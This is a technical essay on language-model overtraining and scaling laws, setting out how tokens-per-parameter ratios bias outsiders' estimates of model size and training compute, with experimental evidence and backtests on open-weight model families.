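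Applying such ratios to a frontier model means extrapolating far beyond the evidence. The laws are based on models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the forecasts extend to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest amount of training compute in the experiments. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), Roberts pointed to a released 350-million-parameter model with 80,000 training tokens per parameter that falls near the forecast. One small model is weak support, since its developer may have had other reasons for keeping it small. The method also counts a success whenever any attempt is right, which assumes a reliable way to identify the right one, and it leaves out the compute needed for checking.

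### Pope's hundredfold estimate

The engineer Reiner Pope gave the boldest estimate for frontier models in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that current models might be overtrained by a factor of about 100. Pope was lead author of the 2022 study that Sardana and colleagues cite for their 1% figure.

Pope starts from the heuristic that when one cost rises as another falls, their sum is often lowest where the two are equal. He applies it to pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving, giving each a third of the compute. A served token needs a third of the arithmetic of a training token, but Pope assumes that generation is only about 30% as efficient as training, so the two factors roughly cancel. A model should then be pretrained on about as many tokens as it serves.

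Pope guesses that a large lab serves 500 million tokens a second, that a single model handles a tenth of them, and that a model is replaced after two months. That model would serve somewhat over 200 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Patel had heard from an unnamed source that a frontier model was trained on 150 trillion. Pope then assumes about 100 billion active parameters, for which the Chinchilla rule gives 2 trillion training tokens. The 200 trillion figure is 100 times that. Pope said the error bars were big.

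Pope's traffic figures hold up surprisingly well against Google's reported usage. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's API, the service through which developers use its models, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, or about 530 million a second. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that this one model processed 100 trillion tokens between 18 November and 4 December, or roughly 70 million a second. At that pace it would pass 350 trillion in two months. But these counts mix prompts with generated text and include cached tokens, which the service has already processed and can reuse with little compute. Pope weights traffic by compute, and by that measure it could be much lower.

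The equal-cost heuristic is weaker. Making two costs equal minimizes their total when one rises with model size at the same rate as the other falls, as with x and 1/x. Training compute doesn't follow this pattern along an equal-loss curve. Under the refitted law, serving and training compute are equal at the optimum only if the model is overtrained about sevenfold. If serving and reinforcement learning each use as much compute as pretraining, as Pope supposes, the best overtraining factor is about 21. A factor of 100 would be optimal only if together they used four times as much compute as pretraining.

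One can also drop the heuristic, keep Pope's other numbers and solve Sardana and colleagues' condition for the training tokens that would make 100 billion parameters the best size:

| Uses of the model that count | Training tokens, refitted law | Training tokens, Hoffmann's coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trillion served tokens, FLOP only | 34 trillion (17×) | 70 trillion (35×) |
| The same, at 30% efficiency | 76 trillion (38×) | 154 trillion (77×) |
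| The same, plus 200 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning | 122 trillion (61×) | 247 trillion (about 120×) |

The multiples are relative to 2 trillion tokens. Pope's answer is near the upper end of the range, and the better-supported coefficients give a factor of about 17 to 61. The last row also assumes his reinforcement learning budget. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that labs were generally spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, though that may have changed since. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. If those rates held generally, a lab would do best to spend about half as much on reinforcement learning as on serving. This is a reason to doubt an equal three-way split, but a factor of two is small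 compared with the other uncertainties.

Company accounts provide a rough check on how spending is split between training and serving. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving. Two Chinese developers spent even less on serving relative to research. MiniMax spent $38 million on serving and $142 million on research, while Z.ai spent $9 million on serving and $183 million on research. From these figures, serving does not appear to cost several times as much as training. But the research figures include experiments and abandoned runs as well as the models that reached customers, and a fast-growing company trains its models to serve the larger traffic it expects next year. The final training run of a popular model could therefore still cost much less than serving it.

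### What holds labs back

Both the lifetime-cost formula and Pope's argument depend on how much a model will be used, which nobody knows when training starts. Sardana and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a developer can predict demand. Google's API traffic grew by 40% in the three months before Rijo's report, a rate that would nearly quadruple it in a year. Demand can also fall short of the forecast. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes a company with multi-billion-dollar cloud commitments and customers who are free to leave. Pope would scale down the expected traffic to allow for the chance that a model fails to reach the frontier and gets little use.

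A wrong forecast of serving demand raises a lab's total compute only modestly. Suppose a lab plans to serve ten times as many tokens as the compute-optimal training set contains. Under the refitted law, it will use about 21% more total compute than with perfect foresight if the true multiple is one, and about 29% more if it is a hundred. Saving compute therefore gives a lab little reason to choose one ratio over another several times as high, which makes it harder for outsiders to work out what the lab did.

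The supply of text is a harder limit, at least for large models. A model with 300 billion active parameters would need 300 trillion training tokens to reach 1,000 per parameter, about eight times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. DCLM-Pool, a raw collection of web text, holds 240 trillion tokens, most of them low quality. If 50 trillion were good enough to use, the developer would have to train on them six times. Repeating text a few times does little harm, and developers can add text from outside the web or generate more with other models, so 300 trillion may be possible. But a model with 10 billion parameters needs only 10 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio, so it doesn't have this problem.

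Training compute also limits overtraining. Training the 300-billion-parameter model would take 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, over five times the 10^26 FLOP ceiling that McCandlish gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Within that ceiling, a developer could train it on only about 56 trillion tokens, or 185 per parameter.

A larger model can also be worthwhile for hard tasks. Repeated attempts help when a model has a fair chance of success each time, but if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, ten attempts give it only about a 1% chance. Roberts and colleagues deliberately chose tasks simple enough for their small models, so their results don't cover this case. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis of more capable systems, found that models with more training compute scored higher at every level of inference compute.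 A model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 25 times as much inference compute to compensate, and scores eventually stopped rising. That comparison varies total training compute, not how a lab divides it between parameters and tokens, so it isn't evidence against overtraining. It does show why a lab selling answers to hard problems can't simply replace its best model with a small one and more attempts.

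### Flagships and their smaller siblings

An outsider can be fairly confident that a closed model with many users has more than 20 training tokens per parameter. Any serving cost raises the optimal ratio, and so do repeated attempts. The exceptions would be models whose developer ran short of text, or built them mainly for research or for teaching smaller models and expected few customers.

The amount of overtraining varies by model, so a single figure for a whole company would be a mistake even if its traffic forecasts were public. Suppose two models will each serve 20 trillion tokens. For one with the quality of a compute-optimal 10-billion-parameter model, that is 100 times the optimal training set, and the refitted law recommends about 850 training tokens per parameter. For one with the quality of a compute-optimal 500-billion-parameter model, it is only twice the optimal training set,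 and the law recommends about 50. The larger model would need fifty times the traffic of the smaller one to justify the same ratio, and it would run into the limits on text and compute before reaching that ratio.

For a small, cheap model, several hundred to a few thousand tokens per parameter is a reasonable starting assumption. For a flagship, the plausible range is about 50 to perhaps 1,000, though only models with moderate active sizes and very heavy use are likely to fall in the upper part. The flagship range alone leaves active size uncertain by a factor of about 4.5 when training compute is known, and training compute uncertain by a factor of 20 when active size is known.

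## Controlled experiments: what extra tokens do to small models

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law almost entirely to models with fewer than about 100 training tokens per parameter, while many commercial models use several hundred or several thousand. The error estimates so far assume that the law still holds at those ratios. An outsider who works from test scores also has to assume that two models with the same loss get similar test scores, however they reached that loss. Several groups have trained small models far past the usual ratio, and their results bear on both assumptions.

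### Does the law still predict loss?

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 151 million to 6 billion parameters, at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling as the ratio rose, and the average score on a large collection of standard tests kept rising. But only the smallest models exceeded 1,000 tokens per parameter. The 2.5-billion-parameter model was trained at up to 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model only at 20.

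They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own results several times, first using only the runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter and then adding longer ones. The fitted curve became flatter with the longer runs included, which means the fit to the shorter runs alone had overestimated how much extra text would help.

To see what this does to an outsider's estimate, take a model with 1 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens per parameter. An estimator who knows only its loss, and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, looks for the model at that ratio with the same loss. If that model has k billion parameters, the size estimate is k times too high. The estimated compute is proportional to 20k² and the true compute to 1,000, so the compute estimate is too low by a factor of 50/k². The value of k depends on the coefficients:

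| Coefficients | Drop in loss from 20 to 1,000 tokens per parameter | Size estimate | Compute estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sardana and colleagues, runs up to 100 | 0.47 | 7.3× too high | 1.1× too high |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 0.29 | 3.5× too high | 4.1× too low |
| Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla law | 0.27 | 3.8× too high | 3.4× too low |

These figures are approximate because Sardana and colleagues give their exponents to only two decimals, but the direction is clear. If extra tokens bring less than the law predicts, the overtrained model matches the loss of a smaller ordinary model than the law predicts. This makes the size error smaller and the compute error larger than the law implies.

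Epoch AI's refit, in the last row, doesn't share the first row's fault, though I expected it to because it also rests mostly on ordinary ratios. Its predicted drop is slightly smaller than the one from Sardana and colleagues' full set of runs, so the errors calculated earlier from the refit hold up reasonably well here. The warning applies more to Hoffmann and colleagues' original coefficients, which give a drop of 0.36.

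The choice of coefficients matters even more when the model's size is already known, perhaps from serving data, and the number of tokens has to be estimated. Suppose the fit to all runs is right, and the billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens. Given the same loss, the fit to ordinary runs would yield an estimate of only about 170 billion tokens, making the compute estimate roughly six times too low.

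None of Sardana and colleagues' curves, including the full fit, matched the very long runs of their smallest model. They suspect that the formula isn't flexible enough to cover small and larger models at once. The longest run, at 10,000 tokens per parameter, also used a batch six times as large as that model's other runs, which complicates the comparison. They acknowledge that, with only 47 runs, their coefficients may be quite uncertain.

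They also found no sign of the minimum model size that the additive law implies, because loss never levelled off. But this was a weak test, since loss would still be falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter whether or not the minimum exists. Under the refitted law, the loss of a model with 150 million parameters would fall by about 0.10 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and could fall by at most another 0.07 after that.

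### Predicting a long run from short ones

Samir Gadre and colleagues put the law to a more direct test in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at ratios from 5 to 640. Their version of the law assumes that α and β are equal, so they can write loss in terms of compute C and tokens per parameter M:

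L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

Here η is half of α. The bracket depends only on the ratio of tokens to parameters, so training at 640 tokens per parameter, for example, multiplies the compute needed for a given loss by the same factor at every scale. On a log-log plot of reducible loss (the part above E) against compute, each ratio should give a straight line parallel to the others. Gadre and colleagues found such lines, and Sardana and colleagues found nearly parallel ones for ratios between 20 and 500.

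With equal exponents there is also a closed formula for the cost of overtraining. At the best ratio M*, the two terms in the bracket are equal, and it follows that the compute needed, as a multiple of the minimum, is

[cosh(η × ln(M/M*))]^(1/η)

where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^−x. Taking M* as 20 and η as 0.178, half the average of the two refitted exponents, gives 1.6 at 200 tokens per parameter, 2.7 at 640 and 5.5 at 2,000. The unequal exponents gave almost the same answers earlier.

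For their main test, Gadre and colleagues fitted the law to five small runs and predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. That run took 300 times as much compute as the five together. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss, as was the same fit's prediction for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Under the refitted law, a 0.7% error in the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss would change the implied minimum compute by about a quarter, much less than the factor of 2.7 that comes from ignoring its overtraining.

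Four of the five small runs had 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth, an 11-million-parameter model, had 320. That one overtrained run took little compute, but it was enough to separate a from b in the fit. When every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the bracket in the formula always has the same value, and no amount of data can separate the two.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* reports a harder version of the test. The team fitted its Train-to-Test laws to 85 ordinary models from Porian and colleagues' experiments, then trained 21 heavily overtrained models in the same way and compared them with the laws' predictions. The average error was 2.8% for the law that predicts loss and 8.4% for the one that predicts accuracy. Both laws somewhat overestimated how well the overtrained models would perform, as Sardana and colleagues' results would suggest.

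### Repeated text, different data and model shape

In these experiments the developers had plenty of fresh text. A lab that wants a very high ratio may have to repeat its best text, which can make the usual scaling law much too optimistic. For *InfoLaw*, a ByteDance study, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted web text by quality and trained models on different mixtures of it. In the mixture with the most high-quality text, 80% came from the best 5% of the collection, so the models saw that part about 16 times. The usual scaling law, fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, then predicted lower losses than larger models achieved.

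At 850 million parameters, the mixture that repeated its best text 16 times did as well early in training as one that repeated it 10 times, but finished with a worse loss. Earlier experiments had found four passes harmless. Liu and colleagues replaced compute in the scaling law with a measure of information that counts each repetition for less. The revised law, fitted to 27 runs at 3.6 times the compute-optimal ratio, predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens, to within 1%. It also worked at 25 times the optimal ratio.

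When a lab repeats its training data heavily, the model's loss reflects less training than it received, so a capability-based estimate misses more of the compute. A scaling law that overstates the value of tokens has the same effect. Knowing how much text the lab owns wouldn't show how often it repeated that text, because the same number of training tokens could come from one pass over a large dataset or ten passes over a smaller one.

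The best ratio also varies with the data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two modern web datasets, with no clear trend as compute grew.

Two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, can still differ in loss because of their shape. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) extends the Chinchilla law to include the ratio of a model's width to its number of layers. For *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025), Bian, Yu and colleagues trained over 200 models, all at about 100 tokens per parameter, varying the width and the share of parameters that goes to attention. Loss was lowest at an intermediate value of each. They used the results to design a 3-billion-parameter model that was slightly more accurate than one with the architecture of Meta's Llama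 3.2 and processed up to 42% more tokens per second.

A lab that overtrains to cut serving costs also has strong reason to optimise the model's shape. An outsider would underestimate this model's size if they judged it by speed, and overestimate it if they judged it by its better loss. Neither error is large compared with those from overtraining.

### Do models with equal loss score alike?

On average, the answer seems to be yes, as long as the models share their training data. When Gadre and colleagues plotted average error on 17 tests against loss, models with very different ratios fell on one curve for each training dataset. The curve has the form

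error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants (this k has nothing to do with the size factor above). By predicting loss from compute and then error from loss, they forecast the average error of the 1.4-billion-parameter overtrained model to within 3.6%. Sardana and colleagues also found a tight relation between loss and average score across their whole range of ratios.

Individual tests were much less predictable. For Gadre and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama dataset, the forecast of the 17-test average was off by only 0.05%, but the forecast for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, was off by 26%. On another dataset, the HellaSwag forecast was off by 82%. The accurate forecast of the average also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Without a 1.4-billion-parameter run, its error rose to over 10%. An outsider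 with only one or two published scores for a closed model therefore has much weaker evidence than the 0.05% error suggests.

Loss may also be an unnecessary step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores directly from size and tokens. They trained 130 models, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, at five ratios up to 160, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. If Q is the share of questions a model gets right, corrected for guessing where the test is multiple-choice, their law is

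−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula has no constant like the E in the Chinchilla law, because a perfect model could answer every question. It was fitted without any of the runs at 160 tokens per parameter or the largest runs at other ratios, and it predicted those runs' scores with an average relative error of 6.4%.

In a separate comparison, predicting scores directly from compute gave an average error of 2.0% on larger models, while predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss gave 6.4% to 6.7%. The two-stage method often fitted the smaller models better but extrapolated worse, because errors in the first stage carried into the second. An outsider who converts a test score to a loss and then the loss to compute takes the same two steps in reverse, and should expect errors to carry over in the same way.

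Krajewski and colleagues fit separate coefficients for each benchmark. A benchmark with its own exponents has its own curve of equal scores, so two models on the same equal-loss curve could get the same average score while one did better on some tests and worse on others.

Nicholas Roberts, who later led the Train-to-Test work, found a similar pattern with Chatterji and other colleagues in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025). They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters on nine compute budgets, and looked for the best size at each budget separately for factual questions and for code. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for code. Some of this difference came from the mixture of training data, since adding more code made larger models better for code too. But the difference remained when they compared the two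 skills at equal shares of relevant training text. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and so need more parameters.

An overtrained model should therefore look bigger when its size is estimated from coding tests than from factual ones. If an outsider finds a large gap in that direction, overtraining is one possible reason, though heavy post-training on code could also produce it. The experiments don't show how large the difference would be in a frontier model.

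The choice of validation text had a similar effect. At the smallest budget, the best model size differed between validation sets by over 30% for the standard training mixture and by almost 50% for some other mixtures. At the three largest budgets, it still differed by more than 10%. Near the optimum, differences of this size hardly affect a compute estimate.

Differences in training data are a more serious problem. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examines how models' losses on one text relate to their losses on another. Changing the pretraining data shifted this relation substantially, while changing the tokenizer or the architecture made little difference. Similarly, when Gadre and colleagues trained models on English web text, their predictions of loss on code were often far off. Closed labs don't publish their data, so an outsider can't assume that a closed model and an open one with equal loss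 on one text would also have equal loss on another, or score equally on a test.

### Scores after fine-tuning

Most of these experiments stopped at pretraining, and overtraining may make post-training less effective.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. They used the same data for each version and chose the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for each. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was also about 2% worse on reasoning and question-answering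 tests, and fell to roughly the level of the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

Someone who saw only the finished models could not have detected the last 1.5 trillion tokens, which made up half the pretraining compute of the 3-trillion-token model. If a compute estimate based on scores was exactly right for the 1.5-trillion-token model, it would have been too low by a factor of two for the 3-trillion-token model.

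Springer and colleagues attribute this to what they call progressive sensitivity. As pretraining goes on, a given change to the parameters does more damage to what the model has learned. At first the base model improves faster than the damage from fine-tuning grows, so more pretraining still gives a better fine-tuned model. Eventually the damage grows faster, and the fine-tuned model gets worse.

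The OLMo versions came from a single training run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters, perplexity rose more in models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in those models. Smaller fine-tuning updates reduced the increase but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

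I doubt this effect is large in commercial models. The losses were a few percent, and a lab can test its fine-tuning at several points and change the method. Springer and colleagues also saw no such decline in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that model had only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it is unclear whether its larger size prevented a decline or it hadn't trained for long enough to show one.

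The Train-to-Test team checked whether the advantage of their overtrained models survived fine-tuning. With budgets for training and answering fixed, smaller models again got more attempts at each question. Before fine-tuning, the best overtrained model beat the best ordinary one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model with about 27 attempts succeeded on 49.9% of questions, compared with 27.3% for a 455-million-parameter model with about two attempts.

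That is the fairest of the eight comparisons, because the larger model had about 21 tokens per parameter. On five of the other tasks, the ordinary model had 901 million parameters and only about five tokens per parameter by the 6ND formula, so it was undertrained. On several tasks, both models got almost everything wrong; for example, they scored 0.14% and 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

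The team then fine-tuned the models on three of the tasks. Overtrained models still did better on all three, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters was somewhat lower than before. On SciQ, another set of science questions, an 84-million-parameter model with about 600 tokens per parameter reached 66.8%. The best ordinary model, with 347 million parameters and about 35 tokens per parameter, reached 57.6%. The smaller model had about 12 attempts and the larger one about three, so the result doesn't show that the smaller model would have won with one attempt each.

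Together, the two studies suggest that a lab can still benefit from overtraining once a model has been post-trained, but that the extra compute is less visible in finished models than in base models. Post-training also raises scores, and an outsider can't tell from a finished model's score alone whether overtraining or post-training raised it more.

### The distance to frontier models

The largest runs behind these results are small by current standards:

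| Study | Largest model | Highest ratio | Compute of largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sardana and colleagues | 6 billion | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Gadre and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 640 | 7.6 × 10^21 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 17 billion | 160 | about 4 × 10^22 |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 billion | 25 times optimal | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo models | 7 billion | 3,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
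| Train-to-Test team | 0.9 billion | at least 3,100 | 2.6 × 10^19 |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 800 times the largest run in the table and 2,500 times the largest that any of these groups trained for its own experiments. Only the smallest models were trained at high ratios of tokens to parameters. No model here with more than about a billion parameters was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, and Krajewski and colleagues' 17-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 20.

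For loss, the gap is less worrying than it looks, because the parallel lines suggest that the compute multiple for a given ratio doesn't change with scale, at least over the range the experiments cover. For a dense frontier model trained mostly on fresh text, I would trust the multiples at a few hundred tokens per parameter to within perhaps a factor of two. At several thousand tokens per parameter, the evidence comes from models so small that even the direction of the law's error could change in larger ones.

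The relationship between loss and test scores is harder to extrapolate. Gadre and colleagues left MMLU out of their main set of tests because their models did little better than chance on it, while current frontier models score near the maximum on most tests of that kind. Krajewski and colleagues didn't test mixtures of experts, and Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to later work, though both techniques are now common in commercial models.

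Open-weight models provide some evidence at larger scales than these experiments, but without the same controls. Qwen3-8B was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter and used about 13 times as much compute as the largest run in the table.

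## Open model families: testing the estimates where the answer is known

Many developers of open-weight models also publish training token counts, and their models are far larger than the ones in those experiments. Anyone can therefore test the Chinchilla rule on such a model by estimating its size or training compute as if it were unknown, then comparing the estimate with the true value.

The table below covers four generations of Meta's Llama and three of Alibaba's Qwen, with some models from Google (Gemma), DeepSeek and Moonshot (Kimi) for contrast. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* and the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, which compile them from developers' reports. The figures for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 come directly from the developers' reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of active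 parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 | 143 | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| Llama 1 65B | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 22 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 | 8.4 × 10^22 |
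| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 17 of 109 billion | 40 trillion | 2,350 | 367 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 17 of 400 billion | 22 trillion | 1,290 | 55 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
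| Qwen2 72B | 2024 | 72.7 billion | 7 trillion | 96 | 96 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 | 554 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 248 | 248 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,125 | 1,125 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
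| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 22 of 235 billion | 36 trillion | 1,640 | 153 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 519 | 519 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 of 1,000 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 16 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
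| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 of 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 113 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 of 1,600 billion | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The Qwen rows end with Qwen3, from 2025. Alibaba said it used considerably more data for Qwen3.5, according to The Decoder. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the later flagship's training data as undisclosed. NVIDIA (2026) describes a downloadable Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. Outsiders know its size exactly but have to guess its token count, as they would for a closed model.

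### Higher ratios over time, lower ratios with size

In 14 months, the training ratio of Meta's smallest general-purpose Llama rose from 143 tokens per parameter to 1,875, and the ratio of its 65-to-70-billion-parameter models rose about tenfold. Epoch AI's table lists two large open models from the summer of 2022, BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B, at only 2 and 3 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

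The largest dense models show little of this rise. Meta's flagships went from 22 to 29 to 39 tokens per parameter over three generations, and two other large dense models, Falcon-180B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, had 19 and 26. Flagship ratios jumped only when developers switched to mixtures of experts, which cut the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 400 tokens per active parameter but 22 per total parameter, about the same as Llama 1 65B. So Epoch AI's trend comes partly from the change in architecture and only partly from developers using more text.

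The trend may already have slowed for flagships, because their active parameter counts are growing again. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 104 billion active parameters, over three times as many as Kimi K2. If the ratio of training tokens to active parameters had kept growing 3.1-fold a year, it would have reached about 1,240 in August 2026. At that ratio, Alibaba would have needed about 118 trillion tokens to train the Qwen3.8 model with 95 billion active parameters, more than three times what it used for Qwen3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio is 673, well below the trend.

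Within one generation, the ratio of training tokens to parameters falls steeply as models get larger. Meta trained all three Llama 3 models in the table on about 15 trillion tokens, so the ratio fell from 1,875 to 39 as size grew fiftyfold. Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens for every Qwen3 model. Once a lab has collected and filtered its text, training a small model on all of it takes relatively little compute. Llama 3 8B took about 2% of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* notes that the smaller members of model families are also overtrained to make serving cheaper.

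Google trained larger Gemma 3 models on more tokens: 2 trillion for the 1-billion-parameter model, 4 trillion for the 4-billion, 12 trillion for the 12-billion and 14 trillion for the 27-billion. Even so, the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from 2,000 in the smallest model to 519 in the largest.

A ratio taken from one model can therefore be badly wrong for other models in the same family. Thompson (2023) includes "Llama 3 scaling laws" at 1,875 to 1 in a list of data ratios that starts with Chinchilla. That ratio belongs only to the 8-billion-parameter model, and it reflects Meta's choice for that model rather than a compute-optimal ratio.

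### The backtest

Suppose an outsider knows that training Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but doesn't know its size. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter, they would calculate a size of √(6.3 × 10^24 / 120), or about 229 billion parameters, 3.3 times the true figure. If they knew the size instead, they would assume 1.4 trillion training tokens and arrive at 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 10.7 times too low. The same calculations for other models give:

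| Model | True size | Size estimated from compute | True compute (FLOP) | Compute estimated from size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 562 billion (1.4× too high) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 (1.9× too low) |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 229 billion (3.3× too high) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^23 (10.7× too low) |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 77 billion (9.7× too high) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 (94× too low) |
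| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 120 billion (15× too high) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^21 (225× too low) |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 billion active | 199 billion (9× too high) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^22 (82× too low) |

The backtest shows that real developers depart from the rule by factors ranging from two to over two hundred. It doesn't check the arithmetic, because each error follows from the model's ratio by the formulas derived earlier.

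The true compute is slightly uncertain even for a model this well documented. Epoch AI lists Llama 3 70B at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP in its table of ratios, but uses 6.3 × 10^24 as the true value when testing its benchmark-based estimates. The higher figure would raise the size estimate from 229 billion to 257 billion parameters, a small difference compared with the error from the assumed ratio.

An outsider could also estimate a model's size and training compute from its loss. Testing this method directly would require each model's loss on the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used, but the refitted law predicts how large the errors would be. For Llama 3 70B, the size estimate would be 2.6 times too high and the compute estimate 1.6 times too low. For Qwen3 8B, the size estimate would be 4.8 times too high and the compute estimate 10 times too low.

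Replacing 20 with the ratio from another model in the same family can make the estimates worse. If an outsider applied Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1,875 to Llama 3.1 405B, their estimate of its size from its compute would be 58 billion parameters, about a seventh of the true figure. Their estimate of its compute from its size would be 49 times too high. The uncorrected Chinchilla rule is off by less than a factor of two in both cases.

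Models in the same family often share a dataset, so it makes more sense to assume a number of tokens than a ratio of tokens to parameters. The tracker's models with at least 10 billion parameters, a release date between January 2025 and February 2026, and a published token count were trained on 6 to 40 trillion tokens. An estimate of 15 trillion for all of them would be off by at most a factor of 2.7. DeepSeek-V4, released later, also falls within that margin.

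Tokens per active parameter varied 64-fold across the same models, from 188 to 12,000, so even the best single ratio would have put some compute estimates off by a factor of eight. For estimating size from compute, assuming a fixed ratio works about as well as assuming a fixed token count, because the size estimate is off by only the square root of the error in the ratio. However, 15 trillion tokens is easy to choose in hindsight, and a closed lab may have a much larger dataset.

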